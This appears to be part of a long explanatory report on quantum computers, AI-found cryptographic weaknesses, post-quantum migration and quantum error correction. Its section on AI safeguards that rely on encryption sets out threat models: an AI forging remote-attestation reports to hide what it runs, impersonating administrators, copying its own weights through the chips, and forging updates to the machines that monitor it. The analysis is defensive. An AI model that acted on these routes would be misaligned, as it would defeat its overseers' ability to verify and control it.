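A quantum computer could calculate the secret keys that protect many encrypted messages. How much this would help a superintelligence is less clear than it was a year ago, because AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in encryption using ordinary computers, and governments and companies are replacing the codes that a quantum computer could break.

### How Shor's algorithm finds factors

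In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers in polynomial time. Most of the method is ordinary arithmetic, and the quantum computer is needed only to find a period, which is the number of steps after which a sequence repeats.

To factor 15, pick a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 7. Multiply by 7 again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 15. The sequence runs 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, so its period is 4. Because the fourth step gives 1, 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. That number also splits into two parts:

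7⁴ − 1 = (7² − 1)(7² + 1) = 48 × 50

Fifteen divides the product of 48 and 50 but neither number alone, so it must share a factor with each. Euclid's method for finding common factors, which is fast even for huge numbers, gives 3 for 48 and 5 for 50.

Some starting numbers fail. For example, 14 has period 2, and the same trick produces 13 × 15, which gives no new factor. For a product of two different odd primes, at least half the possible starting numbers work, so a few attempts are usually enough.

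An RSA key, the usual target, contains a number of about 617 digits. Its period can be hundreds of digits long, far too long to find by stepping through the sequence. For the number 15, a quantum computer could find the period like this:

1. Prepare a superposition of the exponents 0 to 15, using four qubits.
2. In a second set of qubits, calculate the remainder of 7 raised to each exponent.
3. Measure the second set. If the result is 4, only the exponents 2, 6, 10 and 14 remain, each with amplitude ½.
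4. Apply a quantum Fourier transform to the exponents and measure them.

After step 3 the remaining exponents are four apart, but measuring them straight away would give just one of them at random. The next run would probably leave a different set, so repeating the experiment wouldn't help. The Fourier transform solves this by rotating the amplitude of each exponent x by xy/16 of a full turn for each possible outcome y, then adding the results:

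| Outcome y | Turn for 2 | Turn for 6 | Turn for 10 | Turn for 14 | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 | cancel |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | cancel |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | reinforce |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reinforce |

Only the outcomes 0, 4, 8 and 12 remain possible, each with probability 1/4. Dividing them by 16 gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The denominator of 1/4 or 3/4 is the period. The outcome 8 suggests a period of 2, but 7² leaves a remainder of 4 instead of 1, so the user knows to run the algorithm again. For larger numbers the fractions are only approximate, but a standard calculation recovers the denominator. Nearly all the computation is in step 2, which takes thousands of multiplications of very long numbers.

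The best published classical method for factoring large numbers is the number field sieve. Its running time grows with the number's length, more slowly than exponentially but faster than any polynomial. In 2020 a team used it to factor an 829-bit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core.

### Which codes are vulnerable

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use the key to encrypt a message, but decrypting the message requires a private key, which is easy to calculate from the primes. An attacker who factors the product can therefore decrypt the message.

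Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve and a rule for adding them. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point Q obtained by adding k copies of a starting point P together. To find k, a quantum computer calculates aP + bQ for many pairs of numbers a and b. Since Q equals kP, increasing a by k and reducing b by 1 leaves the result unchanged. This shift is a period in two dimensions, and finding it reveals k.

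Computers use these public-key methods to agree on a secret key with a stranger and to sign data, which proves where the data came from. They then usually encrypt the data with AES, a cipher in which both sides use the same key. AES has no known period to exploit, so the main quantum threat to it is Grover's algorithm, which would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ tries to find a 128-bit key. At a millisecond per try, that would take about 460 million years, and a 256-bit key would take far longer. But an attacker who recorded two computers agreeing on their AES key could use Shor's algorithm to recover the key from that exchange and read the data without attacking AES.

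### How large a machine it would take

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million, again assuming one error per thousand operations and an error check every microsecond. The new method does its arithmetic with small remainders, so the computer never has to hold the whole 2,048-bit result at once. This cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400 but raised the Toffoli gate count from 2.6 billion to 6.5 billion. The rest of the reduction in physical qubits came from storing idle qubits more densely and from a more efficient way to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates use.

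Further reductions followed in early 2026. The startup Iceberg Quantum used error-correcting codes that pack logical qubits more tightly but require connections between distant physical qubits. Google Quantum AI studied elliptic-curve cryptography, and researchers at Caltech and the startup Oratomic studied it for computers whose qubits are neutral atoms, which lasers can move during a computation.

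| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 2,048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | 2,048-bit RSA | under 1 million | under a week |
| Iceberg Quantum, 2026 | 2,048-bit RSA | under 100,000 | about a month |
| Google Quantum AI, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
| Caltech and Oratomic, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | about 26,000 | a few days |

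The smallest machines in the table depend on hardware that nobody has yet demonstrated at that scale. Elliptic curves are easier targets than RSA because their keys are much shorter. Google withheld its circuits to avoid helping attackers and published a cryptographic proof that it had them.

Longer RSA keys add little protection against quantum computers. Moving from 2,048 to 3,072 bits makes the known classical attacks about 65,000 times as hard, but only roughly triples the number of gates a quantum attack needs.

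### What AI has found without a quantum computer

A quantum computer would add nothing where a superintelligence could break the code on classical chips. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks. One gets past older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. NIST, the US standards agency, stopped approving keys that short for new signatures at the end of 2013, so the weaknesses mainly endanger neglected equipment. AI has also found weaknesses in HAWK, a signature scheme that its designers submitted to NIST as a possible post-quantum standard.

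A more serious warning came on 2 December 2026. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects classified systems, said in a joint statement with two other US cybersecurity offices that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use." (The statement uses the current US administration's name for all AI, "Super Intelligence.") After consulting the companies, the three offices judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat."

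The agencies left several important facts open:

- They named no algorithm, so their statement does not establish that RSA or elliptic curves are broken.
- They did not give the size of the weakness. Cryptographers may call a code broken if an attack is faster than expected, even if it would still take thousands of years.
- They did not disclose whether the attacks need a quantum computer.
- They did not report that anyone had used the discoveries against a real system.
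- Their reassurance does not rule out a threat to a few valuable targets, or a threat that grows later.

If AI found a way to cut the work of breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, that would be a major discovery. But a billion computers, each performing a billion steps a second, would still need about 40,000 years to recover one key.

Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies describe the weaknesses as mathematical, which means that an ordinary software patch couldn't remove them. They say the discoveries do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and they are keeping their methods secret. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief technical officer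 of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also called the discovery new and valid. But neither the companies nor the US government has identified the affected standards, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026).

Outsiders have tried to work out the answer from the NSA's technical advice, which tells operators to look for several kinds of cryptography, including elliptic curves other than the large P-384 and P-521. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. This inference is plausible, but Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the NSA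 could have made the same choices without any new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm from each family, so the ones it leaves out aren't necessarily insecure.

There is also some hearsay. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken in the cryptographer's sense. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which the government had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. But in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin concludes that since the NSA still accepts RSA, AI has probably made no progress on factoring.

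Elliptic curves therefore seem likely to have some weakness, but how serious it is remains unknown. If a superintelligence could break 256-bit curves with little computation on classical chips, a quantum computer would help little against them. It could still help a great deal against RSA, unless the superintelligence also found a fast classical way to factor large numbers.

### A quantum algorithm found by AI

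Two days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic published a separate result that does need a quantum computer. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA signs data.

Both standards depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The underlying problem is to find secret numbers from equations that contain small errors. Suppose the secret numbers are 4 and 7, and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 17. An attacker might see these equations, each of which is off by 1:

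3s₁ + 5s₂ ≈ 14
7s₁ + 4s₂ ≈ 4

Solving the equations as if they were exact gives 11 and 3, which are far from the true values. An attacker could try every pair of values when there are only two unknowns, but no practical method is known for solving equations with hundreds of unknowns.

In an unstructured lattice, the coefficients are random, so the public key is large because it has to contain all of them or rely on some way to generate them. In a structured lattice, each row of coefficients is the previous row shifted by one place, and the number that wraps around changes sign. One row then determines a whole block, which makes encryption faster and keys smaller. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use such blocks, each with 256 unknowns. The new quantum algorithm exploits the pattern in these blocks.

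For a fixed number of blocks with n unknowns each, the algorithm takes n^(O(log n)) steps. This is called quasi-polynomial time, because the exponent grows, but only as slowly as a logarithm. To see why such an algorithm can be both important and useless at present, suppose that the old attack took 2^(n/2) steps and the new one took 2^(16(log₂n)²). These formulas are invented, but they show the pattern:

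| Unknowns per block | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ steps | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps |

The new attack is much faster for huge blocks and much slower for the size people actually use.

Anthropic shared its drafts with outside cryptographers two weeks before publishing them, including members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number (Otto, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, 2026). The panel calls the attack "galactic." The best earlier attacks are also impractical but would take far less computation.

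The standards' more secure versions also limit the algorithm's advantage, which appears as blocks get larger, because they use more blocks and keep the size of each at 256. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the size of the errors and other details strongly affect whether an attack works. Ryan recommends that people who already use the standards do nothing for now, because a hurried change could introduce a worse mistake.

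Some of Anthropic's findings weaken confidence in lattices, but its researchers found no better classical attack on the mainstream lattice systems and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Three companion papers also strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured systems, though less efficient, can resist quantum computers.

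The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice. They would have to be far larger than the recent ones for RSA, where the estimated number of qubits needed fell more than 200-fold in seven years, from 20 million to under 100,000. A 200-fold saving here would reduce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations only to about 2⁹⁹². A practical attack would therefore need a new idea that greatly reduces the exponent, and a superintelligence might have one.

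This is the clearest case so far of AI expanding what a quantum computer could do. The AI-written quantum programs described earlier mostly reduced the resources needed for tasks people already knew quantum computers could do. Here AI found a far better quantum method for a problem cryptographers chose because they believed quantum computers couldn't solve it efficiently. Human researchers had tried too. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced an efficient quantum algorithm for a related lattice problem, but readers found a fatal error within eight days.

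The new algorithm also has no known classical equivalent, so the advantage comes from the quantum computer. Today's list of quantum algorithms is therefore a poor guide to what a superintelligence could eventually do with one. But the algorithm depends on an unusual algebraic pattern, and the companion results suggest that the advantage disappears without it. The algorithm is evidence that more useful structure exists, but it doesn't show that every hard problem has some.

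### The move to post-quantum cryptography

NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, is already widely used. Ryan reports that most web servers and browsers support it, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage. Post-quantum signatures are spreading more slowly because they are less urgent. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, but a forged signature is useful only while people still trust the old key.

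Suppose that an organisation needs its messages to stay secret for ten years, takes five years to replace its encryption, and faces an attacker who gets a quantum computer in year twelve. By then, messages from the first two years will no longer need protection, but those from years three to five still will, and the attacker will be able to read them. The new encryption, in use from year six, doesn't protect these messages because the attacker has already recorded them.

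Decrypting the recordings would still take time. Modern web connections create a new key for each session, so a quantum computer that needs an hour per key could decrypt at most 8,760 sessions a year. At ten minutes per key, it could decrypt about 53,000, still a tiny fraction of the internet's traffic, so a superintelligence would have to choose its targets. Older systems that use one long-lived RSA key to protect many sessions are far more vulnerable, because breaking that one key exposes every session.

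People often assume that their old messages are too boring to steal, and Bellovin says the same of shopping records in SMBlog, while noting that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. A superintelligence could make dull messages somewhat more worth stealing, because it could search millions of them for passwords, trade secrets or blackmail material. But it would first have to decrypt them one key at a time, so the main danger is still to people and organisations that somebody has a reason to target.

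In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up the US government's move to post-quantum cryptography. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) summarises the order and mentions the danger that foreign actors are already collecting encrypted data. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the order sets these deadlines:

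| Deadline | What US agencies have to finish |
|---|---|
| 2030 | Post-quantum key exchange for the most valuable and important systems |
| 2031 | Post-quantum signatures for the same systems |
| 2035 | The whole migration |

Separate rules for national security systems require new purchases to use approved quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, according to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

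The December discoveries make these dates look late. NIST (2026) urges organisations to move faster, starting with their most critical systems, and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian reports that NIST also plans to bring forward the dates for retiring older codes. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, back a faster migration.

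Soghoian warns that a rushed migration to post-quantum cryptography could take down important systems. Schneier, who was surprised by the NSA's advice to move quickly, is concerned that post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new (*NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). Their newness is a good reason to combine them with older algorithms where possible, but it does little to justify delaying migration, since a large quantum computer would certainly break the older ones.

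The NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for equipment that can't yet change. This would help if AI had weakened smaller elliptic curves but not RSA, though it would give almost no protection against a quantum computer.

### Which AI safeguards depend on encryption

Several protections against the theft or misuse of powerful AI depend on public-key cryptography. They don't all fail in the same way.

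**Model weights.** Companies can encrypt stored weights with AES, which a quantum computer would barely weaken. But they often use public-key methods to deliver the AES key or send the weights between data centres. Someone who recorded such a transfer could decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. The model would probably be out of date by then, but it might still be dangerous if its developer had withheld it because it could help make weapons.

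**Software updates.** A computer checks a signature before it installs an update. Anyone who can forge the signature can install their own software, including on machines that monitor an AI. Some devices store the signing company's public key permanently in their hardware, so the company can't replace it remotely.

Digital certificates and login keys prove that a person or program is allowed into a system. An AI that calculated an administrator's private key could log in as that administrator, and the login would look normal in the system's records.

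Some proposals for enforcing AI agreements rely on remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report about the software it is running. An inspector can check the report from another country. An AI that could forge the signature could report an approved program while running a different one.

Breaking a single signature key can do widespread damage. A chip manufacturer may use one root key to vouch for millions of chips, so even a quantum computer that took a month to break each key could undermine the whole scheme. The limit of a few thousand keys a year protects most recorded conversations, but not signatures that depend on a single key. Root keys and keys built into hardware should therefore be among the first to change.

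But an AI wouldn't need to break encryption to copy its own weights. The chips that run the model must decrypt the weights to use them, so an AI that took control of those chips could read the weights directly. Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, has said that attackers typically bypass cryptography instead of breaking it. They steal passwords, exploit software bugs or trick employees. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches.

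AI is making these simpler attacks more common. CyberScoop reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, expect advanced AI hacking tools to become widely available within a year. Those tools run on classical chips. A superintelligence with a quantum computer would probably still start by looking for a bug, because finding one takes fewer resources than running Shor's algorithm for hours or days.

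Codebreaking would add most to an AI's capabilities where simpler attacks fail, such as against organisations with few software bugs and careful staff. An AI could decrypt recorded traffic without touching the victim's computers, so there would be no break-in to detect. It could also forge digital signatures that pass every check. Replacing the vulnerable codes would remove most of this advantage, but attackers could still decrypt traffic they had already recorded.

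Organisations can prepare for the replacements also failing by using a hybrid scheme, which combines two methods so that an attacker has to break both. A common one mixes a secret agreed through a 256-bit elliptic curve with another agreed through ML-KEM. This protects against a classical attack on ML-KEM as long as the curve remains secure. Against a quantum computer, the scheme relies on ML-KEM alone, and if Valsorda is right about the curves, the same may become true against an AI using only classical computers.

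A stronger hybrid would combine two post-quantum methods that use different mathematics. NIST has chosen HQC, which depends on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. CIRG encourages hybrids of this kind and asks NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are less efficient. If each of two methods had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. A superintelligence that is good at mathematics in general might break both, so the benefit is probably smaller.

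CIRG also recommends designing systems so that operators can quickly replace a broken scheme. This matters more as AI improves, because a code that people have studied for decades could fail within weeks. The December discoveries showed that this is at least conceivable. But operators need a safe way to deliver the replacement. If the signature on the update is vulnerable, an attacker can use the update system to install malicious software.

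Signatures built from hash functions are a good choice for that job. A hash function turns any file into a short, scrambled fingerprint, and it has no known algebraic structure of the kind that helped Claude with lattices. NIST standardised such a scheme, SLH-DSA, in 2024. Its signatures are at least about 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature, but the extra size hardly matters for a software update. An AI developer could use them to sign updates to the machines that store its weights and monitor its models, so that it could still change every other cryptographic scheme later.

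## How AI is speeding up quantum computing, and which comes first

As of December 2026, no quantum computer is close to breaking RSA or calculating the energy of FeMoco. AI is helping to improve quantum computers by correcting errors, tuning devices and shortening programs. But AI is also advancing quickly, so a superintelligence could arrive before a quantum computer that would make it better at chemistry and codebreaking.

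### Where the hardware stands

The leading machines have around a hundred qubits. Qubit count is a poor measure of what a machine can compute, because a single error can ruin a calculation. Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, instead measured the largest computation each machine could complete reliably. They ran random programs of increasing size, counting each single-qubit rotation as one operation and each two-qubit gate as two. A machine passed at a given size if, by a standard measure, at least about 61% of the intended result survived the errors.

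| Machine or task | Qubits | Largest reliable computation, or size needed | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 superconducting | 216 operations | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 156 superconducting | 204 operations | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 trapped ions | 1,504 operations | 303 |
| Helios with error correction | 4 logical | 40 operations | 4.9 |
| Breaking 2,048-bit RSA in five days | about 1,400 logical | 250 million operations | 5,700 |
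| One FeMoco energy in five days | about 1,460 logical | 340 million operations | 800 |

Speed is not the main problem, since Willow is already fast enough. The longest reliable computations are about 100,000 times too short.

Error correction made Helios worse in this test because it adds many operations that can fail. But uncorrected machines will soon reach a limit. Proctor and colleagues would be surprised to see one get much beyond 10,000 operations, whereas an error-corrected machine can keep improving as it grows.

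The best evidence that this works comes from Helios, a quantum computer whose qubits are single charged atoms. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored one logical qubit and checked it for errors 20 times in a row. They compared codes with different distances. A code's distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without being detected.

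| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Error rate per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 1 in 200,000 |

The last figure rests on three failures, so the true rate could easily be nearly twice as high. Even so, it is far lower than the record of about 1 in 1,300 that Google reports for Willow at the same distance in *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025).

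Each step up in distance cut the error rate about twelvefold. If that continued, five more steps would bring it below the 1 in 10 billion needed to factor a 2,048-bit number. Each logical qubit would then take 433 physical ones, so 1,400 logical qubits would take about 600,000, not counting the extra hardware for Toffoli gates. This is consistent with the estimate of Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who expects a useful machine to need "less than a million physical qubits" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*).

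Storing a qubit is easier than computing with it. Lavasani and colleagues also ran gates between two logical qubits at code distance 5, with about one error per 14,000 gates, but they used only a restricted set that classical computers can simulate easily.

Rojas also describes a calculation on 70 "error corrected" logical qubits. IBM (2026) announced it in July with the University of Chicago as a computation beyond leading classical simulation methods. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, now reports a revised experiment with 64 logical qubits encoded in 76 physical ones. The machine detects errors but doesn't correct them. The team discards every run that fails a check, keeping about 4 in 10,000. That share shrinks as programs get longer, so the method can't reach hundreds of millions of operations.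 The output is a set of random samples, useful only for testing quantum computers.

Other large counts of logical qubits need the same caution. The company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, but its distance-2 code can detect errors but not correct them, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*. Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran an optimisation algorithm on 12 error-corrected logical qubits, but according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), they did not establish fault tolerance for the whole computation.

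### Correcting errors in time

In error correction, a quantum computer repeatedly measures signs of errors, works out which errors probably caused them, and corrects for those errors before they do damage. AI helps mainly with the second step.

A simple code stores a logical 0 as 000 and a logical 1 as 111. One check compares the first two qubits and another compares the last two. If only the first pair differs, the first qubit has probably flipped. If both pairs differ, the middle qubit has probably flipped. The checks show whether qubits match without revealing their values, so they leave the superposition intact.

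Real codes also have to catch errors in the signs of amplitudes, and the checks can fail too. The computer therefore repeats the checks in every cycle, and a classical program called a decoder looks for the most likely explanation for the whole pattern of results. If the decoder picks the wrong explanation, it can turn a harmless physical error into a logical one.

The decoder also has to keep up with the quantum computer, because some gates can't start until it has finished. Suppose each cycle takes one microsecond and decoding its data takes two. New data pile up during every wait, so each wait is twice as long as the one before. If the first lasts two microseconds, the 30th lasts 18 minutes and the 50th lasts 36 years. The decoder has about a microsecond per cycle on superconducting machines and about a millisecond on trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines, which run more slowly.

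### Decoders that learn

People wrote the standard decoders by hand. The most common method, matching, pairs up error signals to find the fewest or most likely errors that could have caused them. A learned decoder is a neural network that trains on millions of simulated examples and then, often, on data from the actual device. It can learn quirks of the hardware that hand-written methods don't account for.

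Google's AlphaQubit, introduced in *Learning to Decode the Surface Code with a Recurrent, Transformer-Based Neural Network* (2023) and published in *Nature* in 2024, beat the best hand-written decoders on data from Google's Sycamore processor. It made 6% fewer errors than a very accurate but slow method and 30% fewer than an improved form of matching, according to *Bug or Noise?* (2026). But *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports that AlphaQubit needed about 24 microseconds per cycle, which is far too slow for a superconducting machine.

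Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*, largely solved the speed problem for codes of moderate size. Their decoder, AlphaQubit 2, takes less than a microsecond per cycle on the surface code up to distance 11, which uses 241 physical qubits. It is also much faster than other accurate decoders on the colour code, which Helios used and which makes some logical operations easier. The fast version makes about 1 error in 270,000 cycles at distance 11, but long computations need a rate of 1 in 10 billion, which only a slower version reached. Both figures come from simulations that assume better hardware than Google has now.

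A better decoder can reduce the number of physical qubits needed for error correction. Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, simulated a learned decoder that reached about one error in a billion cycles at code distance 15, where standard matching needed distance 19. The shorter distance would save about 40% of the physical qubits. On a more compact code, the decoder made up to 17 times fewer logical errors than a leading fast decoder. It takes about 40 microseconds per cycle, which is fast enough for trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines but not for superconducting chips.

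A team doesn't need Google's resources to train a neural decoder. Lange, Fjeldså and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Neural Decoder for Surface Code Memory and Logic on Superconducting Processors*, trained theirs on a single graphics chip. It beat standard matching on an IBM processor and came close to AlphaQubit on Google's data.

The size of these gains depends on which decoder AlphaQubit is compared with. On Google's data, plain matching reduces errors by a factor of 1.56 with each step in distance, and AlphaQubit by 2.14. At those rates, going from 1 error in 1,000 to 1 in 10 billion takes about 36 steps with matching and 21 with AlphaQubit. But a stronger hand-written decoder reduces errors by a factor of about 2.04 and would need 23 steps, so most of the improvement is available without machine learning.

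On Helios, the learned decoders did worse than the best hand-written one. At distance 5, the hand-written decoder failed 17 times, and two neural networks failed 29 and 37 times on the same data. The networks had trained only on simulated data, so they might improve with data from the machine. Lasers that return ions to their proper states after they drift out of them made a much larger difference, reducing logical errors fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5. Physicists and engineers produced the Helios record, and AI contributed little to it.

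On 2 December 2026, Quantinuum announced that decoding on Nvidia graphics chips during a computation had cut logical errors from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations. Quantinuum credited the chips' computing power, according to the announcement reprinted in Rehman (2026), *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*. The same chips can run hand-written algorithms as well as learned decoders, so the fifteenfold improvement doesn't measure what machine learning adds. The result does show a decoder working fast enough to guide a live computation, whereas Lavasani and colleagues decoded their data afterwards.

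### Tuning the machine and shortening the program

Qubits drift, so a pulse that performs a gate correctly in the morning may be slightly wrong by the afternoon. Engineers normally stop the machine to recalibrate it, but they can't do that during a calculation that runs for days.

*Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* describes an AI agent that Google's researchers trained to tune the Willow processor, using the same error signals that the decoder uses. The agent makes small changes to more than a thousand settings, checks which changes are followed by fewer error signals, and moves the settings in that direction. After experts had tuned the processor as well as they could, the agent cut logical errors by another 20%. When the team deliberately made some settings drift, the agent and an adjustable decoder together made the error rate 3.5 times as stable.

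The team tested this over many short runs, restarting the computation each time. During one long computation, the agent's experiments would add errors, and so far only simulations suggest that the benefit would outweigh them. The simulations also suggest that the method learns just as quickly on much larger processors. That would matter more than the 20%, because no group of experts could tune a million qubits by hand.

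AI also reduces the computing a task needs, as Kohli's agents did for quantum arithmetic. Quantum.world reports that a Harvard-led project has received $12 million to use AI to design error-correcting codes and decoders for particular scientific tasks.

Most of AI's measured improvements to quantum hardware so far are by a factor of two or less, while the hardware falls short by a factor of about 100,000. AI's contribution could grow quickly if it starts to design better qubits, but none of these results shows it doing so.

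### Roadmaps and forecasts

Quantinuum plans to have a fault-tolerant quantum computer by 2029, according to its announcement in Thailand Business News, *Quantinuum Breaks Error-Correction World Record by 10x*. In June 2025 IBM announced plans for a machine with 200 logical qubits by 2029 and one with 2,000, able to run a billion operations, by 2033. The smaller machine would have too few logical qubits to break RSA encryption or simulate FeMoco, but the larger one would have about the right number.

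Past progress has been much slower than these plans require. Proctor and colleagues estimate that the largest reliable computation has doubled in size every 1.4 years on Quantinuum's machines and every 2.1 years on IBM's. At those rates, useful machines would arrive between 2050 and 2070. Progress would have to be four times as fast to meet the early 2030s dates in some roadmaps.

The years 2050 to 2070 are not really a forecast, though, because the trend describes uncorrected qubits, which can't reach that level at all. Error correction should improve much faster once it starts to give a net benefit. Proctor and colleagues calculate that a machine with 10,000 well-connected physical qubits and low error rates, which nobody has built yet, could run up to 2.2 million operations. That is over a thousand times as many as Helios can run, with about a hundred times as many qubits.

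Earlier forecasts from people interested in AI safety were cautious. After Google demonstrated a quantum speedup in 2019, Sevilla wrote in *Quantum Computing*, a report for philanthropists, that the timing was unclear, and cited the physicist John Preskill's view that 30 years was realistic for general applications. In 2020 Sevilla and Jess Riedel extrapolated trends in qubit numbers and error rates. They gave less than a 5% chance that superconducting machines would demonstrate fault-tolerant computation before 2026, and less than a 5% chance that any quantum computer could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number before 2039.

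Whether the 2026 prediction held depends on the definition of fault-tolerant computation. By the end of 2025, superconducting machines had stored logical qubits and performed a few logical gates, but had not run a complete fault-tolerant program of any significant length. The 2039 prediction looks less secure. Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated hardware progress, but since 2020 better algorithms and codes have also cut the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA more than twentyfold. A machine capable of this now seems quite possible in the mid-2030s.

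The timing of superintelligence is at least as uncertain. Some people who follow AI closely expect AI to surpass the best experts in every field by about 2030, and others expect that in 2040 or later. These dates overlap with the plausible dates for useful quantum computers, so either could come first.

### A moving gap

AI affects how useful a quantum computer would be, as well as when it arrives. It increases the advantage of quantum over classical computing when it improves quantum hardware or finds new quantum algorithms, as Claude did for lattices, but reduces that advantage when it improves classical algorithms and surrogate models.

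IBM's 70-qubit calculation shows how quickly the narrowing can happen, even without AI. Simulating it in the obvious way means storing 2⁷⁰ amplitudes, which no computer can do. In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026) noticed that the qubits formed an open row and that the gates between neighbours were of a simple type. They worked along the row from one end to the other, rather than following all the qubits forward in time, and so needed a table of only 2³⁵ numbers. With 256 graphics chips, they checked all the published samples in 37.3 minutes, compared with the 16.1 minutes the quantum computer had taken to produce them. Rojas was therefore wrong to write in December that no supercomputer could check the work in a reasonable time.

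IBM's team then joined the ends of the row into a ring. Manabe and colleagues found that their method cannot handle the ring, so the quantum side has regained its lead for now.

Better classical algorithms have a head start because they can run on existing chips, while many quantum algorithms need large quantum computers that haven't been built. Until those arrive, AI will probably keep weakening the case for building them by finding classical solutions to problems they were meant to solve, as chemists did when they calculated FeMoco's energy classically. The uses most likely to remain are simulating quantum dynamics and, unless AI finds a fast classical method, factoring.

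However, better error-correcting codes make the first useful machine smaller. *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Caltech and Oratomic have simulated codes that hold 195 logical qubits in 975 data qubits, or five data qubits per logical qubit, not counting the qubits that perform the checks. If such codes worked in practice, a machine that breaks RSA might need tens of thousands of physical qubits instead of 600,000.

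### What it takes to build one

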